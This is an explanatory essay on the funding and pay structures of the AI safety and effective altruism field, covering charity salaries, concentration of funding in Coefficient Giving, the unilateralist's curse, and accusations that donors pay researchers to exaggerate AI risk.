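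Another argument for modest pay is that it attracts committed people. In *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations*, Ozden (2022) warned that high salaries would attract people who care less about doing good. Almost everyone in a small organisation makes decisions that matter. For example, a researcher picks which questions to study, and an operations manager helps choose the next hires. People also tend to hire others like themselves, so an organisation could drift from its purpose over several rounds of recruitment.

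Ozden worried about salaries above $150,000, or above 120 per cent of the market rate, becoming routine. Ozden suggested paying up to 80 per cent of the market rate, with a lower percentage for better-paid jobs, so someone who could earn $200,000 in business might get $120,000 from a charity.

Charities can also push up pay by bidding against each other. Suppose two of them want the same candidate, who would accept $80,000, and each thinks the work is worth $400,000 a year to its mission. Each gains by outbidding the other at any salary below $400,000. The candidate ends up doing one of the two jobs either way, so most of the extra money does nothing for the people the charities exist to help. *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid* adds that the best-funded organisations win these contests. New charities lose staff when they most need good ones, and people may persuade themselves that the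 best-funded causes are also the most important. A new group with different ideas also has to match the salaries of the leading organisations it criticises.

This argument works best when the candidate would have worked for an EA charity anyway. If the other employer is a bank or an AI company, the higher salary brings in someone who would otherwise have gone there. Even between two charities, higher pay can steer people towards the job where they would be most useful, if the better-funded charity does better work.

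The post proposed that grantmakers or charities agree on a common salary formula. A lawyer who had worked on antitrust and AI safety replied that an agreement between employers would very likely be illegal in the United States, whatever its effect on the market, and that charities are not exempt. A funder might run less legal risk by capping salaries as a condition of its own grants. In a field where one organisation directs most of the money, such a cap could set pay for much of the workforce and make staff more dependent on that funder's judgement.

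### The case for market pay

A charity that pays much less than other employers should expect to lose candidates, especially those with the best alternatives. But it may not have to match business salaries. If a candidate could earn $75,000 at an ordinary charity and $150,000 in business, an offer of $100,000 would reduce the pay they give up by choosing charity work from $75,000 to $50,000, which could be enough to persuade someone who was undecided.

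Low pay also affects experienced people more than new graduates, because experienced people give up more income and are more likely to have children and a mortgage. In a 2018 survey, leaders of EA organisations reported their biggest shortages in management, operations and expertise in government and AI. Meanwhile, well-qualified young people were struggling to get any job in the movement. Low salaries make this imbalance worse, though they cannot explain all of it, because a young movement naturally has few experienced members.

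Supporters of higher pay doubt that a low salary is a good test of commitment. A candidate with savings or wealthy parents may be able to accept one, while an equally committed candidate with a family to support has to refuse. Willingness to make sacrifices may also be a poor guide to whether someone will look for the most effective way to help. In research led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola, the correlation between people's willingness to give to others, including distant strangers, and their willingness to choose the most effective ways of helping was only about 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

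That evidence is indirect, because the study sampled the general public and measured willingness to give, which is not quite the same as willingness to work for less. The researchers also chose survey questions partly because the answers predicted interest in EA, which could distort the correlation in either direction. A different measure of generosity correlated at 0.39 with effectiveness. Willingness to take a pay cut may also become a more useful sign of sincerity as more people learn to sound like effective altruists in interviews.

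Much of the disagreement is about how many more good candidates higher pay would attract. Suppose a charity with ten staff on $100,000 each doubles everyone's pay and can then fill one more job. Its wage bill rises from $1 million to $2.2 million, so the eleventh employee effectively costs $1.2 million. People who think most suitable candidates care little about money expect results like this. Their opponents reply that EAs in software and consulting would give away far more of their income if they cared so little about it. A charity could raise pay for only the job it cannot fill, but in a 2017 survey about a third of EA leaders worried that this would force them to raise everyone else's pay too.

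The case for high pay is easiest to make for grantmakers, because each one influences so much money. Coefficient Giving reports that each grantmaker on its catastrophic-risk teams is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. An extra $50,000 in salary is half a per cent of $10 million, so it would be worth spending if it attracted someone whose grants did 1 per cent more good. But nobody can measure a 1 per cent improvement in grants, and the same reasoning could justify a salary of almost any size. Ozden raised this worry about large salaries for the heads of funding organisations.

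### How AIM changed its pay policy

AIM, formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship, held pay down for longer than most organisations in the field. Until 2026, all its staff earned between about £42,000 and £55,000 for full-time work, with a median of around £49,000. Pay did not depend on seniority or length of service. Staff used their own computers and phones, and a co-founder took the lowest salary in the organisation for most of its history. AIM says this policy minimised arguments over pay and encouraged the charities it started to be frugal.

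At least three times in 18 months, AIM lost its preferred candidate for a job over a pay gap of about £5,000 a year. Pay was also the most common reason promising people gave for turning down its approaches.

AIM surveyed its staff in April 2026 and found that 35 per cent were at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their pay did not change. Some 47 per cent relied on a partner, family or friends to make ends meet, and 88 per cent were saving less for the long term than they wanted. Most did not feel comfortable asking for the salary they needed, and the internal write-up described a subtle culture of shame about money. AIM had also heard of financial strain, sometimes serious, among founders who had based their own pay on AIM's.

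The survey was small. AIM has a little over 20 staff, and the published percentages all fit 17 replies, which would mean that six people were thinking of leaving and eight relied on others. Staff also had an interest in saying they needed more pay. But the survey could not reach anyone who had already left or turned down a job because of the pay, so it may have understated the problem.

AIM then looked at the pay policies of ten other organisations and considered abandoning its own approach. It decided to keep the principle that pay should depend on need, which 94 per cent of staff supported in the survey. Under the old system, however, nearly everyone had in practice earned about the same whatever their circumstances.

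The new range for full-time staff in London is £40,000 to £90,000. AIM adjusts this range elsewhere by half the difference in the cost of living. Staff fill in a budget that AIM never sees, then ask for a single figure and explain the main reasons for it, such as children, health or debt. AIM does not negotiate or judge how people live. It accepts any request that fits the policy and it can responsibly afford, and it reviews salaries every April or when someone's circumstances change. Experience, performance and market rates do not affect salaries, so two people doing the same job can earn very different amounts.

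AIM's staff asked for salaries well below the maximum, though almost everyone outside AIM who heard about the plan had predicted that they would all ask for it. The average salary rose by roughly £10,000, or about a fifth, which adds up to about £200,000 a year for 20 people before employer taxes.

Staff who had already chosen to work for £49,000 did not ask for excessive pay when they could name their own salary, but newcomers may behave differently. AIM expects future staff to use more of the range, because the old policy had kept out people who needed more money. The reform was meant to help AIM hire and keep people, but AIM has not yet reported whether it has done so.

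Founders of AIM's charities still set their own salaries and pay them out of their first grants. AIM now advises them to work out what they need instead of copying each other, though it considers a lean salary reasonable in the first year. One reader pointed out that many of these grants could not support two founders on £90,000 each, so better pay at AIM might draw people away from starting charities. AIM replied that few people want both kinds of job, and that only four of its staff had founded charities through its programme.

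### Pay and the freedom to leave

How much a salary ties someone to a donor depends on what they could earn without that donor. A technical researcher at METR or Redwood could probably earn a similar salary at an AI company, plus equity. They would lose little money by leaving, but they might end up working for a company whose models they used to assess.

Other staff have fewer alternatives. A programme officer earning $280,000 who falls out with Coefficient Giving could apply for a job with similar pay at the OpenAI Foundation, but there are few such jobs. Someone who runs personnel or IT at Redwood might have to take a large pay cut to leave the field. Redwood itself would struggle to replace its grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant averages at least $35 million a year, more than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give to the whole field in 2026.

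High pay can also make people more independent, if they save it. Suppose a researcher in California earns $300,000, keeps about $190,000 after tax and lives on $95,000. Each year of work then pays for a year without a salary, which is enough time to finish a project that no donor likes or to look for another employer. A colleague on the same pay who spends all $190,000 on a mortgage and childcare saves nothing, and so has more to lose by annoying a funder.

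A modest salary is easier for another employer or donor to match, but it leaves people with less savings to live on while they look for one. At AIM's old median salary of £49,000, an employee in London took home about £39,000 a year. Someone who spent £36,000 of that could save £3,000, roughly one month's living costs. People with a well-paid partner or family money can still afford to resign over a disagreement, but a colleague without either may have to find another job first.

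## Whether one dominant funder is a danger or an advantage

In July 2026 Jack Lewars asked donors to compare a world in which Coefficient Giving is twice its present size with one in which there are two organisations of its present size. The total amount of money is the same in both, and Lewars preferred the second. He founded Ultra Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, and manages a global health fund. His business would gain if donors spread their money more widely, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

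### The risks of relying on one funder

Lewars considers the field too concentrated if no other funder could take over as a grantee's majority funder when its main funder left. He thinks this is true for many grantees of Coefficient Giving and GiveWell. One programme officer with limited time and information can then decide whether an organisation survives.

A dominant funder can influence organisations it has never rejected. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He does not report how often this happens or whether the answer changed anyone's plans. This influence would be hard to measure, because an organisation that drops an idea before applying leaves no rejected proposal behind.

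Lewars also worries that even excellent grantmakers have biases. He thinks people in separate organisations are more likely to make up for each other's mistakes than the same people on one team. Smaller funders often follow the largest one's assessments, so its mistakes can spread. A scandal, or a fall in the main donors' wealth, would also hurt many grantees at once. This happened on a smaller scale in 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX also brought down its founder's foundation.

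Finally, one funder is unlikely to be good at grants of every size. A new group asking for $100,000 needs a quick answer from someone who accepts that it may fail, while a $100 million grant justifies months of checking. Lewars reports that small organisations have waited a long time for GiveWell to evaluate them while they were running out of money. He would like specialised funders to support charities as they start and grow, and GiveWell to fund the best ones at large scale. His own fund, which gives about $3 million a year, would fit in the middle. He thinks it could make much more difference with $50 million to $100 million.

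### How well monopsony describes the field

Lewars compares this situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. The textbook example is a town where a mine is the only employer. To attract more workers, the mine has to raise wages, usually for its existing workers too. It therefore hires fewer people than competing employers would and pays them less than their work is worth to it.

How much less depends on how easily workers can go elsewhere. Economists measure this by the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay rises by 1 per cent. For a monopsonist that maximises profit:

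wage = value of the last worker's output × elasticity ÷ (1 + elasticity)

Workers receive two-thirds of the value of the last worker's output if the elasticity is 2, and 91 per cent if it is 10.

AI companies also want to hire technical AI safety researchers, and some charities have raised salaries to compete, so these researchers are not in the miners' position. In its March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving said that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year at an AI company. It was considering more competitive pay for its own staff and expected to support other organisations in the field in doing the same, which a buyer trying to hold down wages would not do. The comparison with the miners better fits people such as community organisers, whose work few companies would pay for.

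It also fits organisations and research programmes better than individual workers. A charity that has spent three years building a team to study whether AI systems can be conscious cannot easily find another funder for that work. If the main funder loses interest, the programme may end even if each researcher quickly finds a job.

A dominant funder could support the wrong work for years before anyone has clear evidence of the mistake. A company that sells something nobody wants loses money, but a foundation gets no such warning because the people it hopes to protect do not pay for the research.

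### Work that Good Ventures cannot or will not fund

As a private foundation, Good Ventures cannot pay for election campaigns and has little freedom to fund lobbying. Its own preferences also limit what it supports. In his late 2024 review of funding gaps, Todd listed several kinds of work it had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital sentience, outreach to high-school students, and the rationality community, a network around the website LessWrong from which much of AI safety grew. From his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, he estimated that organisations in the affected areas faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others.

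Some organisations have reasons to refuse the dominant funder's money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explained that a policy group's influence depends partly on who funds it. A conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. A second large funder would help these groups even if it agreed with Good Ventures about everything.

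Other supporters of more funders mainly want "decorrelated" funding, in which different funders tend to make different mistakes. Most large funders in the field worry above all that people will lose control of advanced AI. A funder who worried more about a small group using AI to seize power, or who thought public opinion was the main obstacle to safety, would choose different grantees. Nobody yet knows which of these views is right, so basing the whole field's funding on one of them is a large risk.

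Coefficient Giving accepts much of this criticism. In the same 2025 article, it called its own and Good Ventures' share of the funding "concentrated" and invited other donors to correct its blind spots. It gave the example of technical safety research, which advances in AI had made more productive. Coefficient Giving was slow to respond to this change, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had independently supported some of the work in the meantime.

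Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, had explained the delay earlier that year in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). He wrote that a search for a senior outside hire had failed, and that disappointing results from earlier grants had made the organisation cautious for too long. For several years, no one at the organisation was clearly responsible for information security, which includes preventing the theft of AI models, although staff had recognised its importance early. Problems like these are common in growing organisations, but here they affected a whole field because no other funder was large enough to make up the difference.

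Coefficient Giving also says that the grants it can recommend to outside donors are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the least valuable grants that Good Ventures still considers worth making. By that estimate, an outside donor could do as much good with $200,000 to $500,000 as Good Ventures does with $1 million of marginal grants.

The estimate compares some of the best opportunities that Good Ventures hasn't funded with the weakest ones it funds, so it doesn't show that outside donors choose better on average. Part of the advantage comes from who the donor is, since a conservative donor can give a conservative think tank something that Good Ventures can't. The advantage should shrink as new donors fund the best of these opportunities. Coefficient Giving published no calculation for the estimate, which appeared in an article meant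 to attract donors.

### What a large funder makes possible

Good Ventures' share is so large partly because few other donors were interested. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT's release. When it first supported the student project that became MATS, the programme had no permanent full-time staff, and its first group had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time, accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Berger, who discloses that his wife works at MATS, uses it as an example of what early grants can achieve. He chose a successful grant, and another donor might have supported the students if Coefficient Giving had not, although they had few other donors to ask in 2019.

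A field can become less concentrated by losing money. In 2025 Coefficient Giving supplied 72 per cent of AI safety's $566 million. If it had given nothing, the largest remaining funder in the earlier table, Longview, would have supplied only 38 per cent of the total, but the field would have had just $157 million. Lewars wants donors with new money to build up other funders beside Coefficient Giving, and does not want Coefficient Giving itself to shrink.

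A new funder would start with less knowledge. Coefficient Giving's staff have made hundreds of AI grants and seen the results of many of them, and they have access to private information about grantees. Lewars accepts that newer foundations would probably choose worse grants at first.

More funders also mean more administration. Two funders may each give a charity enough money for the same project because neither knows about the other's grant. Charities also spend more time on applications. If one funder's full investigation takes 20 hours of a charity's time, five similar ones take 100 hours. Berger says pooled funds can spare grantees from having to collect money from many sources. Coefficient Giving's first such fund raised $104 million from several donors to fight lead poisoning, and more than doubled philanthropic spending on that problem in poorer countries. Pooling makes grantees less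 dependent on one donor's wealth, but one team still chooses the grants.

In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of starting a large foundation of his own. Many people praised him for avoiding a second set of offices and staff. Lewars thinks a separate foundation would have added more variety of opinion and better protected charities against a scandal. He notes that Buffett left the Gates Foundation out of his mid-year gifts in 2026, but does not claim that concern about concentration was the main reason.

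Lewars doubts that any large funder can more than double its giving in a year, and points out that the Gates Foundation took about 25 years to reach its current level. Coefficient Giving's total still seems likely to double in 2026. It plans much larger AI grants, and in July it raised its planned support for GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion. It can give that billion quickly because GiveWell does most of the work of choosing the grants. But the arrangement makes GiveWell more dependent on Coefficient Giving, so the two are less able to act as a check on each other.

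### The unilateralist's curse

When there are more funders, a harmful project also has more chances to get money. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem, in which several well-meaning people can each act without the others' consent. Each estimates a project's value with some error. If one positive estimate is enough for the project to go ahead, the most optimistic person effectively decides for everyone.

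Suppose each of N funders has a probability p of mistakenly backing a particular harmful project, and their errors are independent. Then:

probability that at least one backs it = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of ten funders independently has a 10 per cent chance of making a given mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. This can happen even if no funder is selfish or unusually careless.

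A well-meant AI safety campaign could do harm by making lawmakers hostile to regulation. Berger wondered whether avoidable oversteps by safety advocates had contributed to the 2024 backlash, and noted that an early version of a California bill seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful opponents.

However, more funders also give good projects more chances to be funded. Suppose each funder has a 30 per cent chance of mistakenly rejecting a good project, again independently.

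| Independent funders | Harmful project gets funded | Good project finds no funder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 65% | under 0.01% |
| 15 | 79% | under 0.01% |

Whether the extra funders are worth having depends on how many harmful projects there are and how much damage they do. If there were 100 proposals, 90 good and 10 harmful, and enough money for all of them, a single funder would back 63 good projects and one harmful one on average. Three funders would together back about 88 good projects and 2.7 harmful ones. The extra funders therefore add about 25 good projects and 1.7 harmful ones, which is an improvement unless a typical harmful project does more than about 14 times as much damage as a typical good project does good. Someone who thinks one reckless project could ruin the chances of regulating AI might believe the damage is that large.

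Lewars takes the curse seriously but thinks it supports having a handful of large, professional funders rather than one. He expects fewer than fifteen of comparable size, since there is not enough money for a hundred. Keeping the number small gives little protection in itself, because the risk in this example is already 41 per cent with five funders and 79 per cent with fifteen. His better point is that a few funders can consult each other before they act; a lone funder has no equal who could talk it out of a mistake.

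Bostrom and colleagues also recommend sharing information, but warn that people often still disagree afterwards. Funders could instead demand stronger evidence when others could fund the same project. In one version of the model, a project's true value and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. Each of four people should then act only if their estimate is at least 1, rather than whenever it is above zero.

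Funders could also agree to let one of them decide. The paper gives the example of a rule that only the tallest member of a group may act, which makes the group no more likely to act wrongly than one person would be. This example contradicts Lewars's claim that none of the paper's remedies gives power to a single decision-maker. The paper does not recommend the rule, though, because nothing would correct the tallest person's errors and few people would accept it.

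A majority vote did better in their model. With three funders and the error rates used above, a harmful project would get money only if at least two funders were wrong, which happens 2.8 per cent of the time. A good project would be turned down 22 per cent of the time. Both rates are lower than for a single funder. But voting gives up most of the benefit for unusual projects that only one funder believes in, and those projects are a large part of the reason for wanting independent funders.

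Bostrom and colleagues concede that much historical progress seems to have come from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have opposed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against discouraging people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have had such strong pressure to conform that some extra independence was useful. If charities and smaller funders already adjust their plans to suit Coefficient Giving, extra independence could be useful in AI safety for the same reason.

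A dominant funder can also make a controversial grant without anyone else's agreement. Open Philanthropy funded the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that the charity Effective Ventures bought as an events venue for £14.9 million in 2022 and sold for £6 million in 2025. Lewars thinks the building was plainly unsuitable, but he objects even more to the grant's assessor sitting on the recipient's board. In reply to the suggestion that a board seat could help ensure the money was well spent, he said a colleague could have assessed the grant while she remained on the board. Lewars himself joined a charity's board after his fund had supported it. He now asks for two second opinions on any further grant to that charity and does not plan to take such a seat again.

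### Whether grantmakers are scarcer than money

If money is plentiful but few people can spend it well, new foundations might only compete for the same staff. Muehlhauser (2026) argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a shortage of grantmakers is already holding the field back. He recruits grantmakers for Coefficient Giving, and the post was a job advertisement. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, through grants and investments. He also wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if the organisation hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

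Julian Hazell, who worked at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, gave a similar account after leaving. He regularly saw plausible proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He also thought that the organisation had probably hired too slowly, and that one organisation's mistake should ideally not affect the field so much.

The shortage depends partly on the kind of grant. Renewing support for a successful charity can be quick, but starting a new organisation takes much longer because the grantmaker has to identify a gap, persuade someone to fill it and help that person begin. Coefficient Giving closed an open call for AI governance proposals so that staff could do more of this work. The change may produce organisations that nobody would otherwise have started, but it also gives the largest funder more control over which organisations exist.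 Coefficient Giving has cautioned itself against a "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that the shortage was as serious as Muehlhauser claimed. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which he has sometimes worked, gives part-time recommenders a month or two to distribute millions of dollars to groups like these. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that approach works.

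Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may be looking for other donors, its next project may be useful but not quite useful enough to fund, or it may be waiting for staff to review it, perhaps because its needs grew soon after its last grant. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most within the past year. Of Muehlhauser's reasons, only the wait for review comes from a shortage of grantmakers. The search for other donors comes from a shortage of other funders, and the rejection of a less useful project comes from a judgement about what is worth funding.

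Another commenter compared the number of grantmakers with the size of the field. If about 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 people make grants, each grantmaker has 28 workers to cover, or fewer than three organisations if the average one has ten people, which sounds manageable. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that the workforce was probably larger, and that the important number was how many people could be working in the field if someone funded them. Nobody knows that number. The commenter also suggested that if money is so plentiful, some grantmakers should perhaps be doing research or policy work.

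Several readers of Muehlhauser's article concluded that Coefficient Giving's posts were empty simply because it was turning down people who could do the job. Muehlhauser said the organisation had extended the deadline for its 2026 hiring round because it had too few applications. But a rejection email from the same round, which an unhappy reader posted below the article, said that there had been more than 1,500 applicants and that only a fraction could advance. Muehlhauser said that the organisation doesn't hire anyone below a high standard, partly because managers have little time to supervise them, and readers suggested hiring more managers.

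Both accounts may be true. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says that the job requires at least a basic understanding of the field and depends on good judgement of people and projects. Most of the 1,500 applicants may have lacked one or the other. But those who just missed the standard matter most, and outsiders can't tell how good they were. If some of them would have made good grantmakers, a second large funder with different hiring standards could put more money to use without hiring anyone away from Coefficient Giving.

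### Whether new funders would think differently

Much of this dispute depends on how correlated funders' errors are. If ten funders always made the same mistakes, they would back the harmful project in the earlier example 10 per cent of the time and reject the good one 30 per cent of the time, as a single funder would. If they all made the same judgement in half of cases and judged independently in the rest, they would back the harmful project about 38 per cent of the time and reject the good one about 15 per cent of the time. Correlation therefore weakens the main arguments both for and against having more funders.

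New funders recruit from Coefficient Giving. Hazell left it for Astralis, and the OpenAI Foundation's head of life sciences also came from there. When Muehlhauser gave four examples of people who had joined his team early in their careers, a reader replied that all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford. People who have trained together and read the same arguments may well favour similar projects after they move to another foundation.

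Lewars thinks funders can recruit more widely, and says about half of his firm's early hires came from outside effective altruism. He also points to roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. Many of them could probably assess a malaria programme, but fewer could judge research on controlling AI systems, so wider recruitment should be easier in global health than in AI safety. His firm also has fewer than two full-time staff on its payroll, so its record is weak evidence of how a foundation with dozens of grantmakers would recruit.

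Funders with similar staff have made different choices. The Tactical Opportunities Fund supported technical research while Coefficient Giving was slow to expand there, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept supporting parts of the rationality community that Good Ventures had dropped. Some of these differences come from what donors will accept rather than what grantmakers believe. Berger says that as more of his organisation's money comes from donors with their own preferences, it becomes less accurate to see the organisation as a single funder making decisions from the top.

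A second funder can also protect grantees without disagreeing with the first. If Good Ventures lost most of its wealth, a charity would benefit from another foundation that shared Good Ventures' opinions but held different assets. Coefficient Giving could provide this protection by advising outside donors, though this would do less to correct its own blind spots. To correct those, some donors would have to take advice from people who see the field differently.

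## The view that donors pay researchers to overstate the danger

Most people who work for AI safety charities have their jobs because a few donors fear what AI might do. A researcher who came to think the danger was small would be arguing against the programme that pays them, and perhaps against their colleagues' jobs. This can distort a field's conclusions even if nobody lies. Researchers may check reassuring results more carefully than alarming ones, or put off the study most likely to find nothing wrong. The managers and grantmakers who could correct them mostly get their pay from the same donors.

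### Andreessen's charge

The best-known version of this argument comes from Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he borrowed an economists' story about the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they believed alcohol did harm, and bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen counted anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" as a probable bootlegger. He wrote that AI safety experts and AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers".

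Andreessen also thought that some people who build AI exaggerate its dangers to make their work seem important, and that worry about AI had become an apocalyptic cult. The cult explanation fits badly with the one about pay, because a true believer would give the same warnings without a salary.

He also conceded that questioning people's motives is not enough. He then argued that AI cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive, and that those who warn of disaster offer no testable hypothesis. The strength of these arguments does not depend on whether safety researchers are paid. Andreessen also has a motive, since his optimism could raise the value of AI companies, as the technology blog Disconnect pointed out.

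### The charge in the Trump administration

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with extinction risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt estimated that a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, had put more than $1 billion into this work. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor, replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits.

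Sacks called this "propaganda money", but the total covers efforts to study and reduce the risk, including technical research that few voters will read. He also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that comparison to show how donations affected public opinion. It also doesn't show whether American opinion changed after the donations were made.

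Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses rather than the dangers that billionaires talk about. That answer is weaker now, because a Politico poll cited in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Donor-funded groups may have contributed to this concern, but so may the heads of AI companies, who have also issued prominent warnings.

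The attacks grew in September 2026, after several of those company heads called for slower development. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that Trump called fears of AI a hoax and that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". A Trump political adviser then claimed, in a memo that circulated in the White House, that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. Much of the memo attacks the movement's beliefs, such as its concern for shrimp and possible machine minds, so the complaint is partly about ideology rather than pay. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company also told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety was "bullshit".

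Some of the accusers also have money at stake. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) argues that Sacks, who has extensive AI investments, steered federal policy to the industry's benefit. The group campaigns against corporate influence in government, so it also has an agenda.

### A version from inside the field

In 2019 Jessica Taylor made a similar argument about forecasts. She had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. She thought money and social pressure were leading people to predict too early a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. A project can justify a larger budget if its goal seems close. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project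 won €1.3 billion from the European Union, and Taylor noted that many people considered it a failure.

Taylor also described an AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would speed up AI. Outsiders could not check such a claim. She thought the field also discouraged criticism, for example by telling sceptics to propose a better method or keep quiet.

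Taylor called the result a scam, though she thought most of the people involved were fooling themselves rather than lying. One reader objected to using that word for honest but biased reasoning. The reader also pointed out that many of the people Taylor criticised were professors, and that most people the reader knew who thought AGI was near worked at nonprofits. Her examples of companies and huge research projects seeking money may therefore have little bearing on these people. Another reader found the essay useful but thought its evidence was weak.

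Taylor did not claim that AGI within 20 years was impossible. The sceptics she cited thought AI's methods were poorly suited to many things that AI has since learned to do. The pressures she described may still have been real, because people can hold a correct belief partly for bad reasons.

### Donor-funded advisers in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers had gained influence in Washington. Part of the report was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit funded by Open Philanthropy that pays fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. An office gets an adviser at little cost, and its permanent staff may not know enough about AI to challenge the advice. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, another press report, described "a small army of adherents" to effective altruism dominating how the White House, Congress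 and think tanks approached AI.

Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a commentary on the Politico report, complained that the network would produce policies that favour Silicon Valley. Sacks complains of nearly the opposite, that these groups want rules that would handicap American AI. Both could be partly right if regulation slowed the industry but hurt small companies more than large ones.

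These reports are good evidence of who paid the advisers and where they worked, but showing that a fellow changed a bill or gave advice they didn't believe is much harder. The legislator, not the donor, supervises a fellow's daily work and can ignore the advice. Selection is a more likely source of bias, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply. Scientific societies have also long placed fellows in Congress, but usually with more varied funders.

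### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas to ask critics who funded them. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff. It had supported SB 53, a California bill on transparency at large AI companies, and had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. A sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home during dinner.

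The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of OpenAI's conduct in the dispute, reprinted all nine requests to Encode in *OpenAI #15*. Several concerned links to Musk or to Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The fifth covered every funder, with the amount and date of each contribution, and the seventh covered all documents and communications about SB 53.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He called subpoenas a routine step when an outside group joins a lawsuit, and said lawyers normally start with broad requests and then negotiate. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said it was looking for funders with "direct equity stakes in competitors". Futurism reported that these funders might include Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic.

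OpenAI had some grounds for asking. An article on MEXC reported that Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk charity that Musk advises. Calvin replied that Musk neither funded Encode nor was behind SB 53, and that Encode had never spoken to him. He said that a subpoena limited to Musk might have been in good faith, but that OpenAI had asked for private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

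*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, received a similar demand at home in August. OpenAI sought all of the group's funding sources and all documents about OpenAI's governance, although the group had taken no part in Musk's case. Kwon said the group's campaign against the restructuring raised the same questions about its funding. Johnston said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund him if it had simply asked.

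Kwon's explanation fits the questions about Musk and Meta better than the request for everything about SB 53. Some people at OpenAI were uneasy too, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment. He responded publicly to Calvin's account at what he called "possibly a risk to my whole career", Fortune (2025) reported. Kwon later said that the time for collecting evidence had ended with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. The company had not shown that a competitor paid for the criticism of its restructuring, and proof of such funding would not have made the criticism wrong.

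### Earlier beliefs, other jobs and company leaders

People feared AI before donors funded work on its safety. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety only in 2015. A hostile commentary in Salon (2024) credits the movement's early members with spreading the idea of AGI through papers, books, blog posts and conferences. This is good evidence that donors did not invent the concern. It is weaker evidence about the people working in the field today, most of whom joined after 2022, when donors were already spending heavily.

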